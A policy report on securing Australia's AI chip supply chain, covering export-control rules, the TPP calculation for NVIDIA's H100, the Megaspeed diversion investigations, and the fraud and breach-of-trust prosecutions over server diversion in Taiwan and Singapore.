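# Securing Australia's AI chip supply chain: traceability, export controls and the protection of know-how

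## How AI chips reach Australia and what needs protecting

AI chips are processors built to train or run artificial intelligence models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), usually sold in servers that hold several of them. Australia does not make AI chips. It imports them, mostly in servers that American cloud companies control, and runs them in data centres in Sydney, Melbourne and a few other places.

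Australian operators need to know that the hardware they install is what the seller claims it is. The United States, whose companies design the chips, wants to keep the most powerful ones from Chinese companies and the Chinese military, and it presses the countries that buy them to help. Australia also has research laboratories and small hardware firms whose own designs are worth stealing. Traceability, meaning the ability to establish a chip's origin, successive holders and present location, helps with the first two concerns but does little to stop someone from emailing a stolen design.

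There is no publicly known case of AI chips being diverted through Australia, meaning sent on from there to a user or country other than the one declared or licensed. Most evidence on diversion therefore comes from other countries, and how far it applies to Australia depends on Australian law and on the records that companies in Australia keep.

### One server, from design to data centre

A server with eight H100 GPUs is one example. NVIDIA, the Californian company that dominates the market for these chips, announced the H100 in 2022. NVIDIA designs the chip, but other companies manufacture it. NVIDIA holds the design, the rated speeds and the serial numbers of the units it has sold.

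The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the silicon. The full design has 80 billion transistors on a die (the bare piece of silicon) of 814 square millimetres (NVIDIA, 2022). Foundries, which are contract manufacturers like TSMC, have records of which customer ordered which wafers, and US rules now require them to find out what the customer's chip can do. This requirement comes from *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS is the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export rules for dual-use items, meaning commercial goods that also have military uses. Its rule requires foundries and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip, roughly one made on a 16/14-nanometre process or finer, is a restricted data-centre chip.

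A designer that BIS has approved or authorised can rebut the presumption by attesting to the chip's performance. An approved packaging company can also rebut it by attesting that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors, as can a foundry that did the packaging itself outside the countries under a US arms embargo. The customer's word alone is not enough. The foundry can estimate the count without the customer's drawings by multiplying the transistor density of its process by the area of the die, which may well overstate the true number but errs on the safe side. Australian chip designers come under this scheme too. A company headquartered in Australia can qualify as an authorised designer only if it agrees to provide information that the foundry passes on to BIS and, since April 2026, has also applied for full approval.

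Packaging joins the die to its memory. In the H100 made for large servers, the die is packaged with five stacks of high-bandwidth memory totalling 80 gigabytes, and the packager's records can link a particular die to particular memory. A server manufacturer then mounts the GPUs on a board. NVIDIA lists the H100 in its own eight-GPU machine, the DGX, and in partners' systems with four or eight GPUs. The manufacturer knows which GPU serial numbers went into which chassis, but it may be the last party to know this for certain, because the GPUs can later be removed with simple tools.

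Large cloud companies tend to buy directly from manufacturers. Smaller Australian buyers usually go through a distributor or reseller, which holds the purchase order, the invoice, the delivery address and any information it collected about the intended use. If the goods leave from the United States, the exporter also files shipment details in the US government's Automated Export System. A server shipped directly from an assembly plant in Taiwan to Sydney requires no such filing, although US export law still applies to it. When the goods arrive, the importer lodges a declaration with the Australian Border Force that gives their value, origin and tariff class, but the ordinary form does not require GPU serial numbers.

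The records split again at the data centre, because the building's owner, the machines' operator and the user of the computing power are often three different parties. *Sovereignty through managed dependence* (Merchant, 2026) describes one such arrangement, a A$7 billion partnership between the Australian company NEXTDC and OpenAI in which NEXTDC supplies the facility and Microsoft's Azure cloud serves the models. A landlord in that position knows who rents the hall and how much electricity it uses, while the cloud operator knows which machines are in it and which accounts use them.

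NVIDIA can usually tell who bought a GPU from it, and an Australian operator can tell what is in its racks today. Several companies in several countries hold the records of what happens in between, and a server can change hands along the way without NVIDIA or the operator noticing.

### What Australia has and what it lacks

According to Merchant, the Australian government has attracted data centre commitments that could grow to more than A$100 billion. American cloud companies have disclosed a far smaller sum for Australia, about US$16.5 billion, compared with US$18.1 billion for Japan and US$36.2 billion for India. Neither Australian figure gives the number of AI chips in the country, which anyone trying to trace them would want to know first.

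Most of the investment comes from American companies, of which Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services are the best known. The government's own systems also depend on them. GovAI, a platform for public servants, runs on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds, and Amazon will operate a A$2 billion Top Secret cloud that should open in 2027. Australian-owned providers such as AUCloud and Vault Cloud are much smaller and also run on imported American chips. Merchant concludes that building more domestic capacity would only replace dependence on an American cloud provider with dependence on an American chip supplier. The concentration probably makes chips easier to trace, because a few very large operators keep careful inventories and have a great deal to lose if they fall out with the US government. They are easier to hold to account than many resellers and small hosting companies, where problems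 seem more likely.

Australia has no plants that make leading-edge chips. The Council on Competitiveness' *Advanced Microelectronics in Australia Factsheet* (2025) lists no large fabrication plants of any kind, limited access to the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and too few people trained in chip design. The factsheet relies heavily on market-research websites for its statistics, but few dispute that Australia lacks leading-edge fabrication. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Australia Needs an AI and Semiconductor Industrial Strategy* favours a large state-backed push into technology, but advises against starting with leading-edge chips because the plants cost so much and a few firms already dominate. It suggests compound semiconductors, photonics (circuits that use light), sensors, quantum hardware, chip-design support and advanced packaging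 instead.

Australia already has people working in several of these fields. Silicon Quantum Computing, in Sydney, builds quantum processors in silicon. Morse Micro, also in Sydney, designs Wi-Fi chips and has foreign foundries make them. In 2023 the University of Sydney's Nano Institute produced a small chip that combines electronics with photonics and handles a wider band of radio frequencies, which would be equally useful in mobile networks and advanced radar. These organisations are small compared with the data centre business, but their know-how originated in Australia, and American export licensing does not oversee most of it.

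According to Merchant, China accounts for about 98% of the world's gallium production, 90% of rare earth processing and 60% of lithium refining. Australia mines a lot of ore, but American buyers need processed material. Merchant finds only one product, the magnet metals neodymium and praseodymium, where Australia's projected share of non-Chinese supply is large enough to give it bargaining power. A second gallium refinery at Pinjarra, in Western Australia, could add gallium. Minerals give Australia some influence in Washington and in Pax Silica, a US-led agreement among partner countries on technology supply chains, but they don't help trace GPUs.

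### Export controls, and why American ones apply in Sydney

An export control is a law that forbids sending listed goods, software or technical knowledge to certain places or people without the government's permission, which is called a licence in the United States and a permit in Australia. Whether an exporter needs permission depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Exporters mostly work this out themselves, by classifying their products and checking their customers. If an exporter fails to apply when it should, the licensing agency finds out only if it investigates.

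During the Cold War these laws dealt mainly with weapons and the means of making them. The United States Studies Centre's *The US AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes how the US government extended them to general-purpose technology, above all in October 2022 with sweeping restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China.

US rules still apply to a chip after the first buyer passes it on. They cover exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. When a Sydney company sells a used GPU server to a Melbourne firm, the sale is a transfer under US law, and the seller needs a licence if the Melbourne firm is a barred user.

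The foreign direct product rule matters because an H100 may never have entered the United States. The rule places a foreign-made item under US jurisdiction if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it is made in a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Foundries in Taiwan use American design software and machine tools, so the rule covers their most advanced chips. For AI chips, the rule applies whatever the destination, and it remained in place after the latest rewrite of the regulations in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). US law also exempts foreign goods that contain only a small share of controlled American parts, but that exemption does not apply under the new control on data centres, so building an American chip into a foreign server does not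 remove it from US control.

Foreign companies obey these rules largely because they want to keep buying the chips. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Commerce Department threatens to blacklist violators and to impose import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the US system on countries that tolerate evasion. This is a serious threat to a country whose data centres run on American chips. But the United States Studies Centre argues that controls become harder to enforce the further abroad they extend, and notes that the bureau's staff had grown only marginally while its workload rose.

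Australia currently faces few US restrictions on importing AI chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers, with Australia in the top one. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. The US still requires licences for exports to China and several dozen other countries on older lists, and BIS has now extended the requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. Australia is on none of these lists.

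A sale to Australia can still require a licence because of who owns the buyer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains May 2026 guidance, which confirms that a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a licence for advanced chips wherever the company is located. A Chinese group's Australian subsidiary therefore needs one, even with a Sydney address and an Australian business number. A distributor that checks only the delivery country would miss this requirement.

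### Which chips the rules cover

BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and AI models consist largely of these operations. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the figure on the maker's data sheet. The bit length is the size in bits of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, their scores are added together, and if it can work at several bit lengths, the highest score counts.

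For the H100 there is a trap in the data sheet. NVIDIA's product page gives 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, with an asterisk. The footnote, in a copy of the data sheet that NVIDIA's partner Cisco hosts, explains that this is the speed "with sparsity" and that the speed without it is half as high. Sparsity is a shortcut by which the chip skips multiplications by zero when the zeros fall in a fixed pattern. BIS does not count it. The right figure is therefore about 989.5 trillion, which corresponds to 494.75 MacTOPS:

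2 × 494.75 × 16 ≈ 15,800

At 8 bits the H100 runs twice as fast, at about 1,979 trillion operations per second without sparsity, and 1,979 × 8 gives the same score of about 15,800. The score multiplies speed by bit length so that a designer cannot lower it by quoting speed at a different precision. Someone who overlooked the footnote about sparsity would get nearly 32,000.

The strictest category, 3A090.a on the US control list, begins at a TPP of 4,800, and an H100's TPP is more than three times that. The category also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density, the TPP divided by the die area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. The H100's density is about 19. Without this second test, a buyer could get the same computing power from a larger number of small, efficient chips. A lower category, 3A090.b, covers chips somewhat below these limits, and high-bandwidth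 memory sold separately has its own entry. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are not covered if their TPP is under 4,800, which excludes most gaming cards. Servers containing a covered chip are listed separately, so the eight-GPU machine in this example needs the same scrutiny as the GPUs inside it.

The rules built on these thresholds change often enough that an Australian company's knowledge of them can easily be out of date within a year. NVIDIA designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the rules for China. The US government restricted it anyway in April 2025, then reversed that decision in July. In January 2026 it published terms in the Federal Register, its official journal, for exporting certain AI chips to China under licence. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States, and the recipient must screen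 its customers to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips.

### Four flows

Protecting the supply chain involves four kinds of movement, which different people are in a position to see and different laws can stop.

Hardware coming into Australia may be counterfeit, altered on the way or made by a supplier that the government does not trust. Using it may also breach US export controls. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips "anywhere in the world" would violate those controls, but after Beijing protested it softened the wording to a warning about risks, according to the United States Studies Centre. An Australian firm considering a cheap Ascend server therefore faces a legal question as well as a security one. Export licences govern what leaves a country, so they do not protect Australia from risky imports. The people who buy, receive and switch on the hardware are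 the ones who can detect problems with it.

Controlled chips may also pass through Australia to a barred user. A seller needs no licence to ship servers to an Australian company at an Australian address, and the servers then go on to someone else, perhaps after a few months in a rented data hall. Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia now all face a licence requirement, so a smuggler who wants a licence-free address in the region has fewer choices, and Australia is one of those left. This is an inference from the rules, and no public evidence shows it happening. US law would treat the onward shipment as a re-export, but Australian customs officers enforce Australian law, which requires permits for items on the country's own control list, the Defence and Strategic Goods List. The government plans to add entries for AI chips to that list.

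Barred users can get computing power from chips that never leave their approved location. A customer in Shanghai can rent GPUs in Sydney over the internet, train a model and download the result. Border officers would not notice this, and an inventory of the data centre would find every chip in place. Only the operator's customer records would show it, and even those would not identify the customer if they had rented through a shell company in a third country. BIS's November 2026 rule targets this kind of remote access and requires data centres, foundries and chip exporters to investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly.

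Know-how is the hardest of the four to monitor. A process recipe, chip layout or set of measurements can leave in an attachment, on a laptop or in the memory of an engineer who changes jobs. Sometimes it passes to a foreign national without leaving the building. The owner still has the original, so may never learn of the loss. A stolen design can be used in every chip the recipient makes from then on, while a diverted GPU provides only its own computing power and wears out in a few years. Australia's quantum firms and university laboratories are more exposed to this risk than its data centres. Colleagues and supervisors are best placed to notice a leak, but few of them think of themselves as exporters.

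## Megaspeed: diversion through an approved customer

Megaspeed International is a Singapore cloud company that bought NVIDIA servers openly, in countries where sellers needed no US licence to deliver them. The US government suspects some of its chips went on to China. Megaspeed denies this, and no court or agency has publicly found that it diverted anything. No charges against Megaspeed or NVIDIA had been reported as of 11 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

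### From games to GPUs

According to *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026), Megaspeed began in Singapore in September 2015 as 7Road International, an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business. It took the name Megaspeed in March 2023, when Huang Le Limited became its owner. Huang Le is another name of Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman who became Megaspeed's managing director that month. In November 2023, ownership passed to a new Singapore company called Swiftdata.

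Alice Huang stopped being a director that November, but the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) describes her as chief executive in June 2025, and Megaspeed dates her departure to 30 August 2025. For about a year and a half, a supplier that checked only the list of directors would have missed the person who, according to the US account, ran the company.

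Bloomberg calculated that Megaspeed's affiliates imported at least US$4.6 billion of NVIDIA hardware between 2023 and November 2025, or roughly US$140 million a month. It described Megaspeed as the largest buyer of NVIDIA chips in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed calls itself an NVIDIA Cloud Partner on its website. There appears to be no public record of when NVIDIA granted that status or what it checked first. The pace of the purchases suggests that approval came quickly, although a buyer can get servers from a distributor without being a partner.

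Much of this buying may have a lawful explanation. Chinese technology companies wanted computing power outside China, and before November 2026 US rules largely allowed them to rent it there. Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company owned by the Chinese technology group Alibaba, had a financial arrangement with Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. Servers that stayed in Malaysia and were used by Alibaba would not have been diverted.

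Some warning signs are easier to see now than they would have been in 2023. Liang reports that Megaspeed and Swiftdata have the same sole director, a Singaporean whose whereabouts are unclear. Liang also reports that reporters who visited Swiftdata's registered address in November 2026 found an interior design firm there. But Swiftdata moved there only in April 2026, long after most of the servers arrived.

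### Three governments investigate

The US Commerce Department opened its inquiry in 2024, after its own monitoring turned up suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked NVIDIA for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June NVIDIA put the company on its "no sell" list. Also in June, US agents and Singaporean police carried out an end-user check at Megaspeed, a visit to verify that a declared customer exists, holds the goods and uses them as stated. They also interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The two departments described these events on 17 November 2026 and announced no charges against Megaspeed.

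Accounts differ on why the Commerce Department paused its inquiry. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the inquiry stalled after NVIDIA's lawyer intervened, while EconoTimes attributes the pause to a request from the Justice Department. The departments' own chronology fits the second account better, but they wrote it in reply to criticism of how they handled the case.

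Singapore is investigating corporate fraud and misrepresentation to suppliers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). The investigation concerns what a buyer told its suppliers, which is a separate question from whether anyone broke US export law. Singaporean authorities complained on 12 November that they had "received limited information or assistance" from the US side during their 2025 inquiry. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said during a visit to Canberra later that month that the investigation would continue, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* (2026).

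Malaysia changed its position within days. On 10 November, the trade minister said Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence or formal foreign request (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). Three days later, his ministry said it was checking with customs whether any of the imported chips had since left the country. It added that official visits to data centres where Speedmatrix was a tenant were routine and did not clear the company.

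That weakens Megaspeed's main defence. In December 2025 the company said that on-site inspections by BIS, the Malaysian ministry and NVIDIA had confirmed no evidence of illicit transfers. The ministry now says it cleared nobody, and the US criminal investigation is still open. NVIDIA says that investigators "debunked" the diversion claims in 2025, though it had stopped selling to Megaspeed that June. In any case, an inspection can show that servers were on site that day, but it reveals little about machines that had already left. Megaspeed has since hired a US law firm to conduct what CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) calls a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs. If the firm matches every purchase to a machine on site and publishes the result, that could settle much of the argument.

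On 23 November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies, including Swiftdata, Speedmatrix and Alibaba's Apex, to its Entity List. Foreign parties on the list can receive US-controlled goods only under a licence, which BIS will refuse these seven by default. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred. A committee of US government departments therefore judged the companies too risky to supply, on a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would apply. Malaysia responded the next day. Its investment agency would advise every data centre operator in the country not to host, lease space to or serve the seven companies, according to *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms* (Faisal, 2026).

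### What turned up in China

Journalists found the strongest public evidence in Chinese loan documents. On 27 November 2026 Bloomberg reported that a GB300 NVL72, one of NVIDIA's most powerful products, was in a Shanghai data centre with ties to Alice Huang and Megaspeed. The rack is about two metres tall, holds 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had once said such systems were too big to smuggle. In *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), The Business Times reports that a company called Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged the rack as security for a loan of 96 million yuan (US$14 million), and that the lender's filing gave a serial number.

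A second borrower at the same site, Shanghai Kezhan, had described a GB200 server, also a Blackwell machine, when it raised 90 million yuan in late 2025. The evidence for this server is weaker because Bloomberg cited no serial number. Reuters separately found that companies linked to Alice Huang had used up to US$270 million of AI computing equipment to raise finance, much of it listed at the same data centre.

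The New York Times then found a wider network, with nearly 400 servers at three companies in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui province (published in The Straits Times as *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang*, 2026). The reporters read hundreds of pages of filings to China's central bank about servers pledged for loans. The filings never mention NVIDIA, but they list serial numbers for "AI high-performance servers" or "modules". The reporters looked these up on the websites of the server makers Super Micro and Gigabyte to learn which processors were inside. Most of the servers contained H100 or H200 chips, and 28 had Blackwell processors. If each held eight GPUs, like the server in the previous section, there would be about 3,200 GPUs in all.

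The type of chip affects what these finds prove. The United States has never allowed Blackwell chips into China without a licence, and H100s remain barred. President Trump decided in December 2025 to allow sales of the H200, so what the H200 servers prove also depends on when they arrived. Many of the filings predate his decision.

The documents are good evidence that restricted hardware reached companies close to Alice Huang. A man who appears to be her husband chaired one of them, Wuhu Century Longteng, until 2024. The documents do not show that Megaspeed bought the machines. Super Micro says it did no business with these companies, which may well be true, because servers often pass through several intermediaries. The US$270 million of equipment that Reuters found equals only about 6% of Megaspeed's known imports. Even if all of it had come from Megaspeed, most of the company's hardware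 would still be somewhere else, possibly where it should be.

### Tracing a rack back to Malaysia

Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that built the Shanghai rack, took three days to say that it had shipped the machine to Malaysia. A server maker gives each machine a serial number at the factory and can link that number to an order when the machine ships, so Gigabyte could look up the number once the Chinese filing made it public. AsiaOne's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (2026) reports that the number matched shipments to a Malaysian customer in late 2025.

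A match like this identifies the machine, its original configuration and its first buyer. Together with the loan filing, it shows that someone declared the machine to be in Shanghai. A dishonest borrower could pledge a server it did not have, but an invented number would be unlikely to match a real Blackwell system that Gigabyte had recently sold in the region.

The match does not show who moved the rack or whether the first buyer knew where it was going. Confirming that the original GPUs are still inside would take an inspection. Gigabyte says it does not know how the equipment reached Shanghai. It has not named the Malaysian customer and declined to say whether Megaspeed was one of its customers. Shipping records reviewed by Reuters show Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary importing NVIDIA hardware between 2024 and 2026 from suppliers including a Gigabyte unit. These records make a connection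 to Megaspeed plausible, but they concern Indonesia, not Malaysia. They also suggest that hardware kept reaching the group after NVIDIA decided in June 2025 to stop selling to it.

The rack could be traced only after the event because Gigabyte's own records ended when the rack left its possession. Gigabyte had obtained written assurances from customers against diversion, but it could not use these to locate a machine a year later. Tracing the rack required a second record, from its later holder, which existed because the holder wanted a loan. A buyer who paid cash would have left no such filing. In the meantime, Gigabyte believed it had sent the same customer further small shipments. It also said that neither US officials nor Taiwanese prosecutors had contacted it.

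Malaysia's export rules should also have applied. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required permits for US AI chips leaving the country, and Gigabyte shipped the rack several months later. Unless someone obtained a permit, the rack either left Malaysia without one or never entered the country.

### What NVIDIA should have checked

US export regulations forbid a seller from going ahead with a sale when it knows a violation is about to occur. Knowledge includes awareness that a violation is highly probable, and the government can infer knowledge from a seller's deliberate avoidance of the facts. BIS tells companies to look for warning signs, such as a customer with little business background or a freight forwarder as the final destination, and to ask questions before they ship. But it doesn't expect a seller to guess what an honest-looking customer will do later.

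Jensen Huang relied on that distinction when he told Congress on 1 December 2026 that NVIDIA had followed the law and had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them to China. The strength of that defence depends on how well NVIDIA checks its customers. Teoh reports that NVIDIA requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49% of their services. This cap concerns who rents the chips, so a partner could comply on paper while some of its servers were moved elsewhere.

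A chip company's vetting staff need to be able to refuse a customer whom the chief executive likes.

On 30 November NVIDIA promised to appoint a chief compliance officer who reports to both the board and the chief executive, and said it would continue to visit customers' sites after delivery to check that products are where they should be. It will also require neoclouds outside the United States (smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for verifying the identity and location of GPUs. The software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, a small part of what NVIDIA has sold. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes a sales executive at an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia who would gladly install the software if that helped his customers get approval, but worries about "vilifying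 an entire region".

The requirement would cover a company like Megaspeed if the chips arrive and the owner switches on the software. As announced, it applies to cloud providers, so it may not cover a trading company or a business that buys servers for its own use. Gigabyte has not said what kind of business its Malaysian customer is, so it is unclear whether the requirement would have caught the Shanghai rack.

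### If an Australian company tried the same

Suppose someone registers a company in Sydney, leases part of a data hall and orders 400 eight-GPU servers through a distributor. The company installs half of them and ships the rest to China. Registration would not be much of an obstacle, because an Australian proprietary company needs at least one director who lives in the country, but a nominee can fill that role.

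Customs would probably let the servers in, because nothing about the purchase would look illegal at that point. To ship them out again, the exporter would have to lodge a declaration and, if the servers were on Australia's control list, obtain a permit. The planned entries for AI chips would make the permit requirement clearer. But an exporter who intends to break the law could still describe the crates as ordinary computer equipment, and the officer at the port has no list of which servers are supposed to stay in Australia.

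The company's bank would know more about the people involved. Australian anti-money-laundering law requires banks to identify the people who ultimately own or control a business customer, and to report suspicious transactions to AUSTRAC, the government's financial intelligence agency. A bank might notice that a new company with no staff was receiving large sums from China. But advance payments from a Chinese client for computing power would look much the same, and the bank does not see the servers.

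A lender that took the servers as security would have more reason to count them. But the kind of search that exposed the Shanghai rack would be harder in Australia. The Personal Property Securities Register, where lenders record claims over goods, provides for serial numbers on vehicles, boats and aircraft, but servers go into a general class of other goods. The lender may keep their serial numbers in its own files, where journalists and customs officers cannot look them up. Malaysian banks became cautious only after the scandal broke. Banking executives told Teoh that about half of all financing deals for planned data centres had stalled.

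Missing machines would be most noticeable at the data centre. An eight-GPU H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so 400 of them need around 4 megawatts before cooling. If the tenant has leased only 2 megawatts, a landlord who knew the size of the order could see that the hall will never hold all of it. But the landlord may not know the size, and has little reason to ask while the tenant pays the rent. The distributor knows how many servers it sold but not how much power the tenant has leased.

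The seller could compare those two facts before delivery by asking for the lease and the power contract. That check would catch a careless buyer, but a more patient one would lease enough space for everything it bought. Megaspeed may have done this, since its Malaysian subsidiary was a real tenant in real data centres. To catch such a buyer, the distributor would have to deliver in batches and release each one only after someone independent had read the serial numbers of the previous batch on site. This would take a few days of a technician's time per delivery, and the buyer could divert at most one batch before the shortfall was found. An ordinary sale to an Australian-owned company needs no US licence, so no licence officer would impose this condition. NVIDIA, the server maker or the distributor would have to write it into the contract and be willing to lose the customer over it.

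## Taiwan and Singapore: prosecuting diversion under local law

A trader in Taipei who sends NVIDIA servers to a Chinese buyer without a US licence breaks American law, but may not break Taiwan's. Many countries have no statute that forbids shipping an American AI chip to China. The US government can bring its own charges, but it then needs custody of the trader, and extradition treaties usually require that the conduct be a crime in both countries. A gap in local law can therefore prevent extradition as well as local prosecution.

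Prosecutors in Taiwan and Singapore have worked around the gap by charging people for allegedly lying while diverting chips. Malaysia has instead made it illegal to ship the chips without a permit.

### A staged inspection in Taiwan

On 24 August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung, a port city near Taipei, charged nine people in a case about Super Micro servers built around NVIDIA's B300 chip. The case grew out of a coast guard drug inquiry, according to 三立新聞網's *意外抓到內鬼！輝達、美超微高層串通「偷賣AI伺服器輸中國」海撈6億* (2026).

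A company called Flying Tiger wanted to resell the servers, which the suppliers did not allow. According to a Central News Agency report by 王 (2026), *搭載輝達晶片伺服器銷中獲利逾6億 台灣分公司經理等8人起訴*, a buyer must be on NVIDIA's list of approved customers, may not resell, and must accept an inspection of its premises if it orders eight or more machines. In February 2025 Flying Tiger took control of a company in Japan to use as a staging post, and it obtained a place on the list. By July it had found interested customers and had a plan to export.

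The inspection was the main obstacle. Flying Tiger wanted 130 servers, supposedly for a data hall run by Chief Telecom, a Taiwanese operator. An eight-GPU B300 server draws about 14 kilowatts, so 130 would need nearly 2 megawatts. Prosecutors say the defendants knew the hall had too little power and bandwidth and hid this with a fictitious lease. *AI Chip Smuggling Nets Nvidia Manager in Taiwan* (Mills, 2026) reports that an NVIDIA manager surnamed Chang and a Super Micro employee then led unsuspecting colleagues around the site. Chang emailed his superiors that the check was complete and asked them to approve the order. Super Micro agreed to sell the servers.

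Comparing a customer's power supply with the size of its order is a sensible check, and an honest inspector would probably have noticed the shortfall here. The check failed because the man reporting the result was allegedly part of the scheme. An inspector from outside the two companies, with no stake in the sale, would have been harder to draw into it.

The servers were to leave in three batches. Of the 74 that reached China, 50 went through Indonesia, 16 went directly and eight went through Japan and Hong Kong, according to AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). Taiwanese customs stopped the last 56, which were declared as bound for Japan, according to Stan's *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* (2026). During the second delivery, a Super Micro sales manager hinted to a colleague who had handled the order that he knew where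 the servers were going. Prosecutors say the colleague gave him a share of the profits to keep him quiet. Flying Tiger's controller made about US$21.2 million on the 74 servers, or about US$287,000 each.

Eight defendants are charged with breach of trust and forgery, and the ninth is accused of helping to siphon money from a distributor. None of the reported charges is for breaking an export control. Under Taiwanese law, someone who manages another's affairs commits breach of trust by betraying that duty for gain. The victim is normally the employer. That fits the accusation against Chang, who allegedly hid from NVIDIA that Flying Tiger was short of money and that Chinese companies were paying for the servers.

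But this offence has little to do with why the United States wants to keep the chips out of China. It also makes the criminal case depend on the suppliers' private rules. If NVIDIA and Super Micro had let customers resell freely and asked no questions, it would be hard to say that Chang had betrayed anyone, and prosecutors would have had little beyond the forged papers. They are seeking the maximum sentence of five years for Chang and three others. No verdict had been reported by mid-November.

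Neither company faces charges. Super Micro told AP that its cooperation with the authorities had led to the arrest of its two former employees. Mills cites reports that NVIDIA dropped more than half of its approved customers in Asia. If so, this may have slowed diversion more than the indictment did, but it also hurt customers who had done nothing wrong.

*立院公聽會討論修貿易法 防堵高階晶片輸出中國* (許, 2026) describes gaps in Taiwan's export law. China is a restricted destination for strategic goods, but the controls on that trade cover only 12 types of chipmaking equipment. They omit chips, so finished processors can be exported to China without the permission that this equipment requires. There is also no corresponding criminal penalty.

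In October the economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said Taiwan would add AI servers and advanced chips to its list and prosecute illegal shipments to China under the Foreign Trade Act. He gave no start date, according to 自由時報's *台灣出手了！龔明鑫證實：AI晶片違規輸中恐負刑責* (2026). Legislators held a hearing on the amendment on 2 November, too late to affect this case.

### Singapore's fraud charges

Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it does act against companies that use fraud to get around them, as the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) explains. Singaporean prosecutors have therefore charged people with deceiving the companies that sold them servers.

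The main case concerns the Aperia Group, a group of three Singapore companies. Between November 2023 and February 2025, its chief executive, finance chief and head of sales allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers they were buying. Early findings suggested that Dell and Super Micro servers had gone on from Singapore to Malaysia (Chua 2026, *Nvidia chips case*). Another man allegedly told Super Micro that he worked for a company called Luxuriate Your Life, which would keep the servers and lease them out. The investigation began with an anonymous tip, so here too the authorities learned of the trade partly by luck.

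To prove fraud, a prosecutor must show that the buyer dishonestly told the supplier something false, but need not show that the servers reached China or that anyone broke a US rule. Proving that the statement was false still usually requires finding out what happened to the servers. The ministry says police could not rely on the companies' declarations in Singapore and needed records from the countries the servers had come from and gone to.

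In the Megaspeed inquiry, police concluded in February 2026 that they did not have enough evidence to establish any offence by Alice Huang over the declarations, but they gave her a stern warning for knowingly giving them inaccurate information. Super Micro, whose sales records police wanted, gave "limited cooperation". In a fraud case the supplier is both the alleged victim and a main witness, and it may be reluctant to explain in court how carefully it checked its customers.

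In November 2026 prosecutors brought 41 charges against Shi Bingzhe, an officer of two companies that had bought 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). That is about twelve times the number that reached China in the Taiwanese case. The charges are for consenting to money laundering, on the theory that the servers were the proceeds of Aperia's fraud. A later buyer with reasonable grounds to believe this can commit an offence without speaking to Dell or Super Micro. But the laundering charges will be much harder to sustain if the court rejects the fraud allegations against Aperia.

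Fraud by false representation carries up to 20 years in prison, and each of Shi's charges carries up to ten years in prison, a fine of S$500,000, or both. Police have also barred the sale of a house worth about S$55 million and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts. Aperia's former chief executive is contesting all 11 charges against him, and his lawyers want the authorities to take "regulatory flux" into account, as Alkhatib (2026) reports in another *Nvidia chips case* article. By 13 November 2026, 21 months after the first defendants appeared in court, five people and six companies faced charges, but no verdict had been reported.

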